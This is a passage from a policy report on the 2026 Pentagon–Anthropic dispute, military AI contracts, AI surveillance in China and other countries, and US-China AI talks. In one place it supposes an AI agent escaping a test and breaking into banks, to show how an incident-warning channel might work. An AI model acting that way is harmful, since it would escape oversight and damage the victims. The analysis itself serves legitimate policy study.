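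In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's view that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions are no defence. The majority also reasoned that even if Anthropic has no hidden switch, it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions for ever. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

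Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulation" alongside sabotage, and Henderson concluded that the word covers deceptive acts, not a restriction that a supplier states openly and enforces honestly. Under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Katsas's point about new versions is sound, but it applies to every AI supplier, including those the Pentagon turned to instead. Anthropic stood out because it had refused a contract term. A written refusal, unlike sabotage, gives the military time to find another product, so it is a good reason to change suppliers but a weaker reason to call a supplier a threat. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon could simply stop doing business with the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court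 arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that the government had needed to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines". Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

The label matters because it worries other customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions, and the company estimated that all the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's ruling lifted Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but not the second designation. A week later, Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

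On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had overturned rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

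### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It published some of the agreement's wording and amended it a few days later, after heavy criticism. Google's contract is not public, but The Information reported parts of it in April 2026. Axios had reported in February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work.

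| | Uses in general | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | Most military and intelligence work | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
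| xAI | All lawful uses | No limit made public | No limit made public |

OpenAI's clause on weapons adds little to existing rules, because it applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The company says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the clause by changing its policy. OpenAI also planned to run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with cleared employees involved. In his memo, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". A refusal built into software can stop a prohibited use, which Anthropic's written limits could not. It also creates the risk of unexpected failure that the Pentagon said it feared.

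The amended clause on surveillance is stronger. It covers tracking Americans through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", the method that worried Anthropic. The word "intentionally" could still allow the military to pick up information about Americans while looking for something else. Even so, the Pentagon accepted a written limit from OpenAI on a subject over which it had just punished Anthropic. This suggests the personal and political quarrel mattered as well as the terms.

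Google's wording is weaker, since "should not" reads more like a shared intention than a prohibition. The reported contract also denies Google any right to veto lawful government decisions.

### How employees and Congress reacted

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the same two uses. Some also filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and in Lin's court 38 people who work on AI warned that punishing the company would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon. In April several hundred Google employees urged the company to turn down classified work, but Google signed an agreement to do it.

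Google's staff had more success when they protested against Project Maven in 2018. The company then promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. By 2026 several companies could offer the Pentagon a model of similar quality, so a refusal by any one of them hurt the military less and gave the others a chance to win its business.

The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee joined two colleagues in urging both sides to settle before the deadline. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to restrict lethal autonomous weapons and ban the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for launching nuclear weapons. Such a law would meet the Pentagon's main objection because elected officials would have set the limits. It would also bind every supplier equally, so no company would lose business by being stricter than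 the rest.

### Whether rivalry with China explains the dispute

China was at most a background reason. In his January strategy, Hegseth justified the "any lawful use" clause as part of a race for military AI, and Michael mentioned China in public. But Trump and Hegseth didn't mention China in the posts announcing the punishment. They accused Anthropic of arrogance, left-wing politics and trying to gain a veto over the armed forces. The passages of Michael's memo that Lin quotes concern the contract, the press and the contractor's operation.

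Both sides could also appeal to the rivalry between states over AI. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described using AI to defeat "our autocratic adversaries" as existentially important. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that the former CIA director Leon Panetta and others argued, in asking for a rehearing, that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

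The government ordered the removal of a model its own defence secretary called exquisite, on the eve of a war in which Maven relied on it. A government that put its lead over China first would have had good reason to keep the model. Officials evidently still wanted Anthropic's technology, since the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to use Mythos in April. Even without competition from China, a defence secretary who disliked outside restraints would probably have demanded the same clause and resented the same refusal, though fear of a rival did make the demand easier to defend.

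The dispute therefore gives only limited support to the prediction that rivalry weakens safeguards. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions under pressure from the Pentagon, but it kept two at great expense. Those two limits remain in Anthropic's terms, and some of its competitors' contracts include weaker versions. They no longer restrict the Pentagon much, because it can choose a supplier with looser terms. Competition among American companies contributed more to this than competition with China did.

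## AI surveillance in China, its export, and its growth elsewhere

Anthropic refused to support mass surveillance of Americans partly because AI can do work that once needed thousands of analysts. China's police already use AI in this way on a very large scale, and companies in several countries sell similar systems abroad. Rivalry between states could encourage such surveillance in four ways. Police contracts may strengthen a country's AI companies, exports may win the country influence, fear of foreign spies may justify more monitoring at home, and officials may reject limits that they think a rival ignores. But governments also watch their own people for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals.

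### How an AI surveillance system works

Most systems follow the same steps.

1. Cameras film streets, stations and entrances, while other devices record number plates and the signals by which a phone identifies itself.
2. Software searches the video for faces, vehicles or behaviour, such as a crowd gathering.
3. A neural network turns each face into a list of several hundred numbers and compares it with lists made from stored photographs. Two pictures of the same person should give similar lists, and the system reports a match if the similarity passes a set threshold.
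4. The system links the match to other records, such as the person's address, travel and police history.
5. Fixed rules or a predictive model decide whether to alert an officer.

With a lower threshold, the software finds more wanted people but also wrongly flags more people who are not wanted. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are wanted. If the software recognises nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it produces nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

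Chinese cities combine these functions in "city brains". *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, which tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste disposal, and had access to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. One town in the district ordered software to spot illegal parking and raise an alarm when crowds gathered, so the same cameras can serve traffic wardens and the police who deal with protests. In September 2026 Hong Kong announced plans for its own city brain. A senior official said it was not meant for surveillance, but Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) points out that the plan includes police systems.

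### The police platform in Xinjiang

The best-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police in Xinjiang, in western China, use to monitor Uyghurs and other Muslims. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called it "the system of systems" in BuzzFeed News' *Here’s How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*. Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch and the German security company Cure53 reverse-engineered the phone app officials use to connect to the platform. Human Rights Watch (2019) estimated that the government had subjected 13 million people in the region to heightened repression.

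The app's code, which Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) analyses, reveals how a record becomes a police visit.

1. Officials enter personal details as specific as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. Checkpoints, cameras and other government offices supply more data.
2. The platform looks for behaviour it classes as unusual. A phone may have dropped off the network, a household may be using too much electricity, or someone may be driving a car registered to another person.
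3. It sends the case to an officer's phone.
4. The officer questions the person and may search their phone for any of 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp and software that hides a user's location.
5. The officer records the answers and whether the police should investigate further.

Much of what the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system in Xinjiang, does requires little AI. For example, it flags people who drive a car registered to someone else, which only requires comparing two names. Face recognition and phone tracking supply data, but the harm comes from how many people the system covers and what the police do after it flags someone. Leaked government documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 show that the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Authorities sent 15,683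 of them, or 64 percent, to detention camps, which China says were vocational training centres.

Early versions of the platform also wrongly classed some people as high risk, Ryan and colleagues report, and police had orders to follow it without question. Under such an order, even an officer with accurate judgment can't correct the platform's mistakes.

### Language models in policing and censorship

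Police can use face recognition to identify people and language models to help them use large collections of text and records. Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 language model to its city brain in February 2025, and many police forces announced similar steps that year. Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, said their system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers.

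In Shanghai, prosecutors use a model that reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the model recommends pursuing must explain why and submit a form for approval. Chinese courts convict 99.7 percent of defendants, so prosecutors were rarely lenient before, but the extra paperwork discourages them from dropping the few cases they otherwise would.

China's censorship rules have created a market for AI. Online platforms must remove forbidden content themselves, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell smaller companies the tools to do it. AI now does much of this work, but Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements and found that companies still hire people to catch satire and coded language. Developers of language models must also exclude any source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal or undesirable".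 In November 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on controlling the internet, including by using AI, according to the European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*.

AI surveillance systems have more difficulty with Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian, because few customers would pay for models in languages with so few speakers. The Chinese state is therefore funding such models, with the stated aim of monitoring communications in those languages.

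Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do. Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that companies at a police exhibition in Beijing in June 2026 said their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A camera can estimate a pulse from small changes in skin colour, but the claim about motivation is especially doubtful, because a large review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found in 2019 that even emotions can't be read reliably from faces. Police who believe the claim could still treat an innocent person's nervousness as evidence.

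### What American AI companies have found

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse, including some run from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government body, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of people's travel. Another user wanted publicity material for a tool to search foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built either system.

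In February 2026 OpenAI described Chinese "cyber special operations", which combine online harassment with pressure on people offline. Its evidence came from one account connected to Chinese law enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister but edited progress reports on other operations for the same user. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a request for a system that would collect posts by "key persons", download their videos and send warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice on data storage but not on how to collect the posts.

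In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a group in China had used Claude from December 2025 to August 2026 to write files on people abroad. Anthropic suspected that the group worked for the state. According to Human Rights in China, the targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, Tibetan organisations, a church in Taiwan and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The group collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings.

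These reports are good evidence of what some officials and contractors want, but they reveal little about how common such work is. Each company sees only its own users, and OpenAI describes the activity in its 2025 report as individual rather than institutional. The companies also promote themselves as builders of "democratic AI", so the reports help their case in Washington. Closing the accounts probably has a limited effect, because China's strategy for cyber special operations favours Chinese open-weight models, according to OpenAI.

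### How police contracts help AI companies

Economists have measured whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy AI and whether the companies that sell it benefit. The main study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), covers face recognition before language models became common. It combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies, 1,095 won at least one contract from the police or another security body.

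The study compares each prefecture, an administrative area below a province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases of face recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. This means that about 18 more incidents of unrest were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter.

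Something else, such as an economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather to isolate unrest that arose partly by chance. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but has no other obvious effect on whether police buy face recognition. With this method the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather that usually increased unrest did so less where police had already bought more AI, which suggests the technology helped suppress protest.

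Police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Two years after their first contract from an area with high unrest, these companies had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 percent, and some of the products were for commercial customers. The contracts brought money and access to government data, such as street video, to train their software on. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, though from a low base, as the whole group of 7,837 had only 176 known export deals.

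Beraja and colleagues do not claim that repression is the main source of China's success in AI. Counting software releases also gives a small product the same weight as a major advance. Since their study, China's best-known AI companies have come from outside the surveillance industry. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba out of online shopping. Police video is useful for recognising faces but would do little to teach a language model mathematics or programming, and a Tibetan-language model for monitoring messages has few commercial buyers. Police contracts therefore probably help China less in the competition over frontier models than they did in face recognition.

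Some American officials have considered the same connection. In 2019, a slide presentation prepared for the US National Security Commission on AI called mass surveillance a "killer application" for deep learning, the technique behind face recognition. The commission's final report two years later proposed stronger privacy protections and did not conclude that the United States should copy China. This evidence does not show that police in either country buy AI to beat a foreign rival.

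### Exports of "safe city" systems

Chinese companies sell foreign governments packages of cameras, software and control rooms under names such as "safe city". *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China accounted for 250 of them and the United States for 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

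| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more of this technology, largely because they are richer. The study adjusted for countries' wealth and distance, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies. It found that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to weak democracies and autocracies than to mature democracies. American exports had no such bias. Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. These purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their elections but may not have caused it, since a government that is already dismantling democracy might buy cameras as part of the same effort.

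The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, so they miss secret sales. They count deals rather than cameras, and include a price for only about 5 percent of the deals. Among the deals with a price, the typical Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million and the typical contract from elsewhere $21.5 million.

Uganda bought a camera network from Huawei for about $126 million, and its police confirmed using the cameras to find suspects after deadly protests in November 2020. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei technicians helped Ugandan officials break into an opposition politician's messages. Huawei denied this.

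The sales may also win China influence, because buyers need Chinese companies for repairs, upgrades and training. The diplomatic benefit is hard to measure. Pakistan, which bought a Huawei system for Islamabad, was among 37 countries that defended China's policies in Xinjiang in a 2019 letter to the United Nations, but it also depended on Chinese loans and weapons. Beraja and colleagues found that accounting for Chinese aid only reduced the bias towards autocracies from 22.2 to 21.8 points. This suggests that the bias comes more from buyers' own demand than from a Chinese campaign to reward friendly governments, although aid is only one way to reward them.

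### Foreign spies and monitoring at home

China's leaders treat foreign threats and domestic dissent as parts of one problem. In 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that AI could help foreign spies and that networks of AI-written messages could threaten the Communist Party's rule (summarised in Cowhig, 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). The warning presents ordinary political speech as something a foreign power might have produced, which gives police who accept that view a reason to monitor everyone.

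In 2023 China widened its definition of espionage to cover any documents or data related to national security and interests. Rules that took effect in July 2024 let state security officers inspect people's phones and computers. Rising tension with the United States may help explain the timing of these changes, but Chinese officials were blaming "hostile foreign forces" for protests long before states competed over AI.

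Fear of foreign spies can also lead a government to protect privacy. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The government, which had long complained that encryption obstructs police, then advised people to use encrypted messaging. In 2025 the Justice Department restricted sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China and other countries of concern, but the restrictions do not stop American agencies from buying such data.

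### American sanctions and American parts

The United States has punished some of the companies behind China's surveillance, while American companies have supplied them. In October 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security put 28 Chinese police bodies and companies on a trade blacklist, citing repression in Xinjiang, which meant American suppliers needed a licence to sell to them. The 28 included Hikvision and Dahua, the largest makers of security cameras, and the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. The Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime in 2021, and in 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new Hikvision and Dahua equipment for sale in the United States.

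The human rights case for these sanctions was strong, but they also served American competition policy, because several of the targets were among China's leading AI companies. The sanctions did not stop the trade. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 92 billion in 2024. The company has a huge home market, and its cameras can use modest Chinese chips because facial recognition needs far less computing power than a frontier model.

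China built its surveillance systems partly with American products. In 2020 the New York Times reported that chips from Intel and Nvidia powered a computing centre in Xinjiang that processed surveillance video. An Associated Press investigation in 2025, based on leaked documents, found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police and other government bodies. It traced part of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to a Chinese company that had once sold IBM's policing software and later developed its own version. The companies said they had followed the law. Washington allowed much of this trade to continue for two decades, which is evidence against the claim that it always put rivalry first.

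### Immigration enforcement and intelligence in the United States

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has become one of the main American users of AI surveillance. In April 2025 it gave Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, software to help choose people for deportation and follow their cases. The news site 404 Media later described another Palantir tool, ELITE, that marks possible targets on a map and gives each address a confidence score. Some of the addresses came from the federal health department. People gave that information to get medical care, so using it for deportation could discourage them from seeking treatment.

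ICE officers can also use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan someone's face and search for a match in government photographs. According to internal documents that 404 Media obtained, people can't refuse the scan, and the government keeps the picture for 15 years even if the person is a citizen. Illinois, which sued over the app in January 2026, said officers had used it more than 100,000 times. In Oregon, the app gave two different names for the same woman.

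Like the IJOP, the American system combines data that people gave to different offices for different purposes. But Americans can challenge their government in independent courts, journalists can publish its documents, and the United States has nothing comparable to the mass detention of Uyghurs.

Domestic politics, not competition with China, explains this growth. Donald Trump campaigned on mass deportation, and in July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion over several years. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas. That use of AI also had a domestic political cause.

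Intelligence agencies give China more weight in their reasoning. In 2023 a senior CIA official told Bloomberg that the agency was building a chatbot to search public information, and linked the effort to competition with China. In 2025 the Intercept reported plans for a single website through which American agencies could buy commercial data. A rival's unrestricted access to data makes it easier to argue for such projects. Cases in which that argument removed a specific legal limit are harder to find. The gap in American law that lets agencies buy data predates the current competition over AI.

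### Police face recognition in Britain and the EU's rules

Britain has used live face recognition more than most democracies. Police put cameras on a van, compare passers-by with a list of wanted people and delete the data of those who don't match. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. The system produced 2,077 alerts, only ten of them false, and led to 962 arrests. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, a far lower rate than in the example with ten wanted people. But eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, and the figures don't include how many wanted people the cameras missed.

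British police also search stored photographs for suspects they have filmed elsewhere, and here accuracy was much worse. Government tests that became public in December 2025 found that, at one setting, the software wrongly suggested a match in 0.04 percent of searches for white people and 5.5 percent of searches for Black people. Police had raised the threshold for a match to reduce this bias, but lowered it again to get more leads after the share of searches that gave possible matches fell from 56 to 14 percent. Competition with other states played no part in that decision.

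In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that police in South Wales had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. Britain still had no law specifically for the technology when the government began consulting on one in December 2025. The next month, before the consultation ended, the government announced that the number of face-recognition vans would rise from ten to 50. Ministers justified the expansion by saying it would help catch criminals. Rivalry with China has affected British purchases mainly by changing the supplier. In 2022 the government told its departments to stop installing Chinese cameras at sensitive sites, but it did not tell them to install fewer cameras.

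The European Union has stricter rules. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. It also bars police from using live face recognition in public except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent a serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use normally needs approval from a court or independent authority, and the country must have passed a law allowing it.

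The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. A police force that uses such a system for ordinary crime must follow the rules, but governments have considerable freedom to decide what counts as national security. France and several other countries pressed for a broad exemption. They could argue, without citing China or Russia, that the EU's treaties already leave national security to each member state. Governments can also expand such surveillance for reasons that have little to do with foreign rivalry. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended.

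### Whether rivalry or domestic politics explains the growth

China's surveillance began well before its current competition with the United States over AI. The national camera programme Skynet dates from 2011. The campaign in Xinjiang began in 2014, after riots and several deadly attacks, and police were building the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) by 2016. The United States did not impose its first broad controls on chip exports to China until 2022.

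The places under the closest watch also suggest a domestic motive. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study in which C4ADS, an American research group, used more than 300,000 procurement records to examine digital surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, where Beijing fears separatism or has faced mass protest. Since the researchers chose these regions in advance, the study can't prove that police spend more there than elsewhere, but it does show what they want the technology for. A law that took effect in July 2026 adds to the demand. It requires schools to teach mainly in Mandarin and forbids parents to pass on ideas that harm "ethnic unity". Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce the law.

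Bureaucracy is another domestic cause of China's AI surveillance. In the RAND study *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Mei (2026) finds that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the many agencies that carry it out. AI lets the leadership see across those agencies without reorganising them, though Mei warns that it may create new weaknesses.

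Cheap technology explains much of the timing of new AI surveillance. Hangzhou and Weiyuan, a county in Gansu, announced their use of DeepSeek in February 2025, within weeks of the release of its R1 model as a free download. No American action that month gave Weiyuan's police a new reason to analyse suspects' movements. Cheap technology could also explain why face recognition has spread to countries outside the race for frontier AI.

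The best evidence for domestic causes is the work of Beraja and colleagues on unrest, because local storms have nothing to do with relations between Beijing and Washington. But to compare prefectures fairly, their method removes anything that affected the whole country in the same quarter. If fear of the United States had led every police force in China to buy more AI at once, the study would not have detected it. Testing for that would require comparing police purchases before and after a foreign shock, such as the chip controls of October 2022, and the study's contract data end in 2019.

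## Talks between the United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at four or more summits since 2024, and lower-level officials have also met. The two governments have made one clear joint pledge, on nuclear weapons, and have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In November 2026 an American official announced a broader understanding on military AI, but it does not appear in China's account of the same meeting.

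### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two specialists in technology policy, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the diplomat in charge of North American affairs at China's Foreign Ministry, led the Chinese delegation. Yang brought officials from the science ministry and other agencies, but the choice of him as leader suggested that China saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States, while the Americans had come to discuss the risks of AI.

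Both governments called the talks constructive. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. It also said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides announced no joint conclusions and held no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the pledge in nearly the same words. The two leaders also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear pledge required little of either country, because neither planned to let a machine make that decision, and American policy had ruled it out since 2022. But China had suspended nuclear arms control talks only four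 months earlier, over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so a matching statement on any nuclear subject was unusual.

The pledge does not cover the software that informs the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who had a few minutes to respond to an AI system's false report of incoming missiles would still control the decision in the sense Biden and Xi meant.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

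Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. He and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, though trade received more attention. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with a promise of "strategic stability" and benefits for businesses and consumers. The governments also planned a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". According to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, this appeared to leave AI, advanced chips and military technology out of the bargaining. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, wrote more hopefully that the visit had helped to put AI into a more pragmatic framework. American and Chinese specialists disagreed more about the relationship as a whole than about the new channels, whose promise DigiChina's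 *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described as uncertain.

Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced more definite plans. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has almost the same sentences, except that the exchange would happen "by" November and be about "Super Intelligence (SI)". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's name for the technology, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super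 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but China continued to call it AI.

Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange because they had already held one. A few days before the summit, officials discussed AI during a round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism. Trade negotiators had thus taken over a subject that security officials and diplomats had handled in Geneva. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the trade talks, also became the main US spokesman on AI talks with China.

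In the last item on the Chinese list, the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This item doesn't mention AI, but officers would probably use the memorandum's arrangements if one country's drone fired on the other's ship. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called China's statement light on details. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability between the countries last.

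China still preferred wider talks. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether Beijing had accepted an American approach limited to safety and warnings. Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China was willing to talk to the United States but still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

### How an incident channel might work

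Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries were still setting it up. Berkowitz had pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would have to give the other. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

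If an AI agent at a Chinese company escaped from a test and started breaking into American banks, four things would have to go right for a warning to be useful.

1. The company notices and tells its government, although it may prefer to fix the problem quietly.
2. Chinese officials decide to warn Washington, which means admitting a failure and perhaps revealing what the model can do.
3. American officials judge whether the warning is honest, since the "accident" could be a cover for a deliberate attack.
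4. They pass on technical details, such as the internet addresses the agent is using, soon enough for the banks to act.

The third step requires relatively little trust because the banks can test the information. If blocking those addresses stops the intrusion, the warning was useful whatever the sender's motives. The first two steps are harder because a government can't report an incident that a company has hidden from it, and it may delay a warning too long if it fears the warning will be used as evidence against it.

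It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026) reported that on 8 October Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, would not say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the question to the departments responsible. By early December there was no public sign of a separate session. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the session. Bessent had said that conversation would advance the dialogue.

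### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

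- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version covers every military decision an AI system makes, including a drone's choice of target. The second and third cover only "major" actions, and Bessent did not define the term. The third is the weakest because it covers only the launch of an operation. A general could order a campaign, let software choose a thousand targets without further approval, and still comply with the third version.

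"Involved" is also a weak word, since it covers an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it. The American strike on the school in Minab would have met all three versions, because people reviewed the target and ordered the attack. Maven and a Chinese swarm under one soldier's command would not clearly break the understanding either.

China's published account differs. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That sentence doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua presents it as Xi's proposal, but uses the word "agreed" for another result, a plan of action for relations between the countries.

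| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, Bessent's account | Shenzhen, China's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any" military decisions by AI, or only "major" actions | AI in general |
| People's role | Control | Involvement | Control |
| Status | Agreement that both governments published | Agreement, according to Bessent | Proposal by Xi |

Xi's words are broad enough to include armed forces, so the two accounts don't contradict each other. Xi may have accepted Trump's point in conversation, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a military promise. Beijing published the Lima pledge when it had agreed on the wording, so the leaders probably had no agreed text this time. Bessent cited no document in the interview. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how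 the understanding would work.

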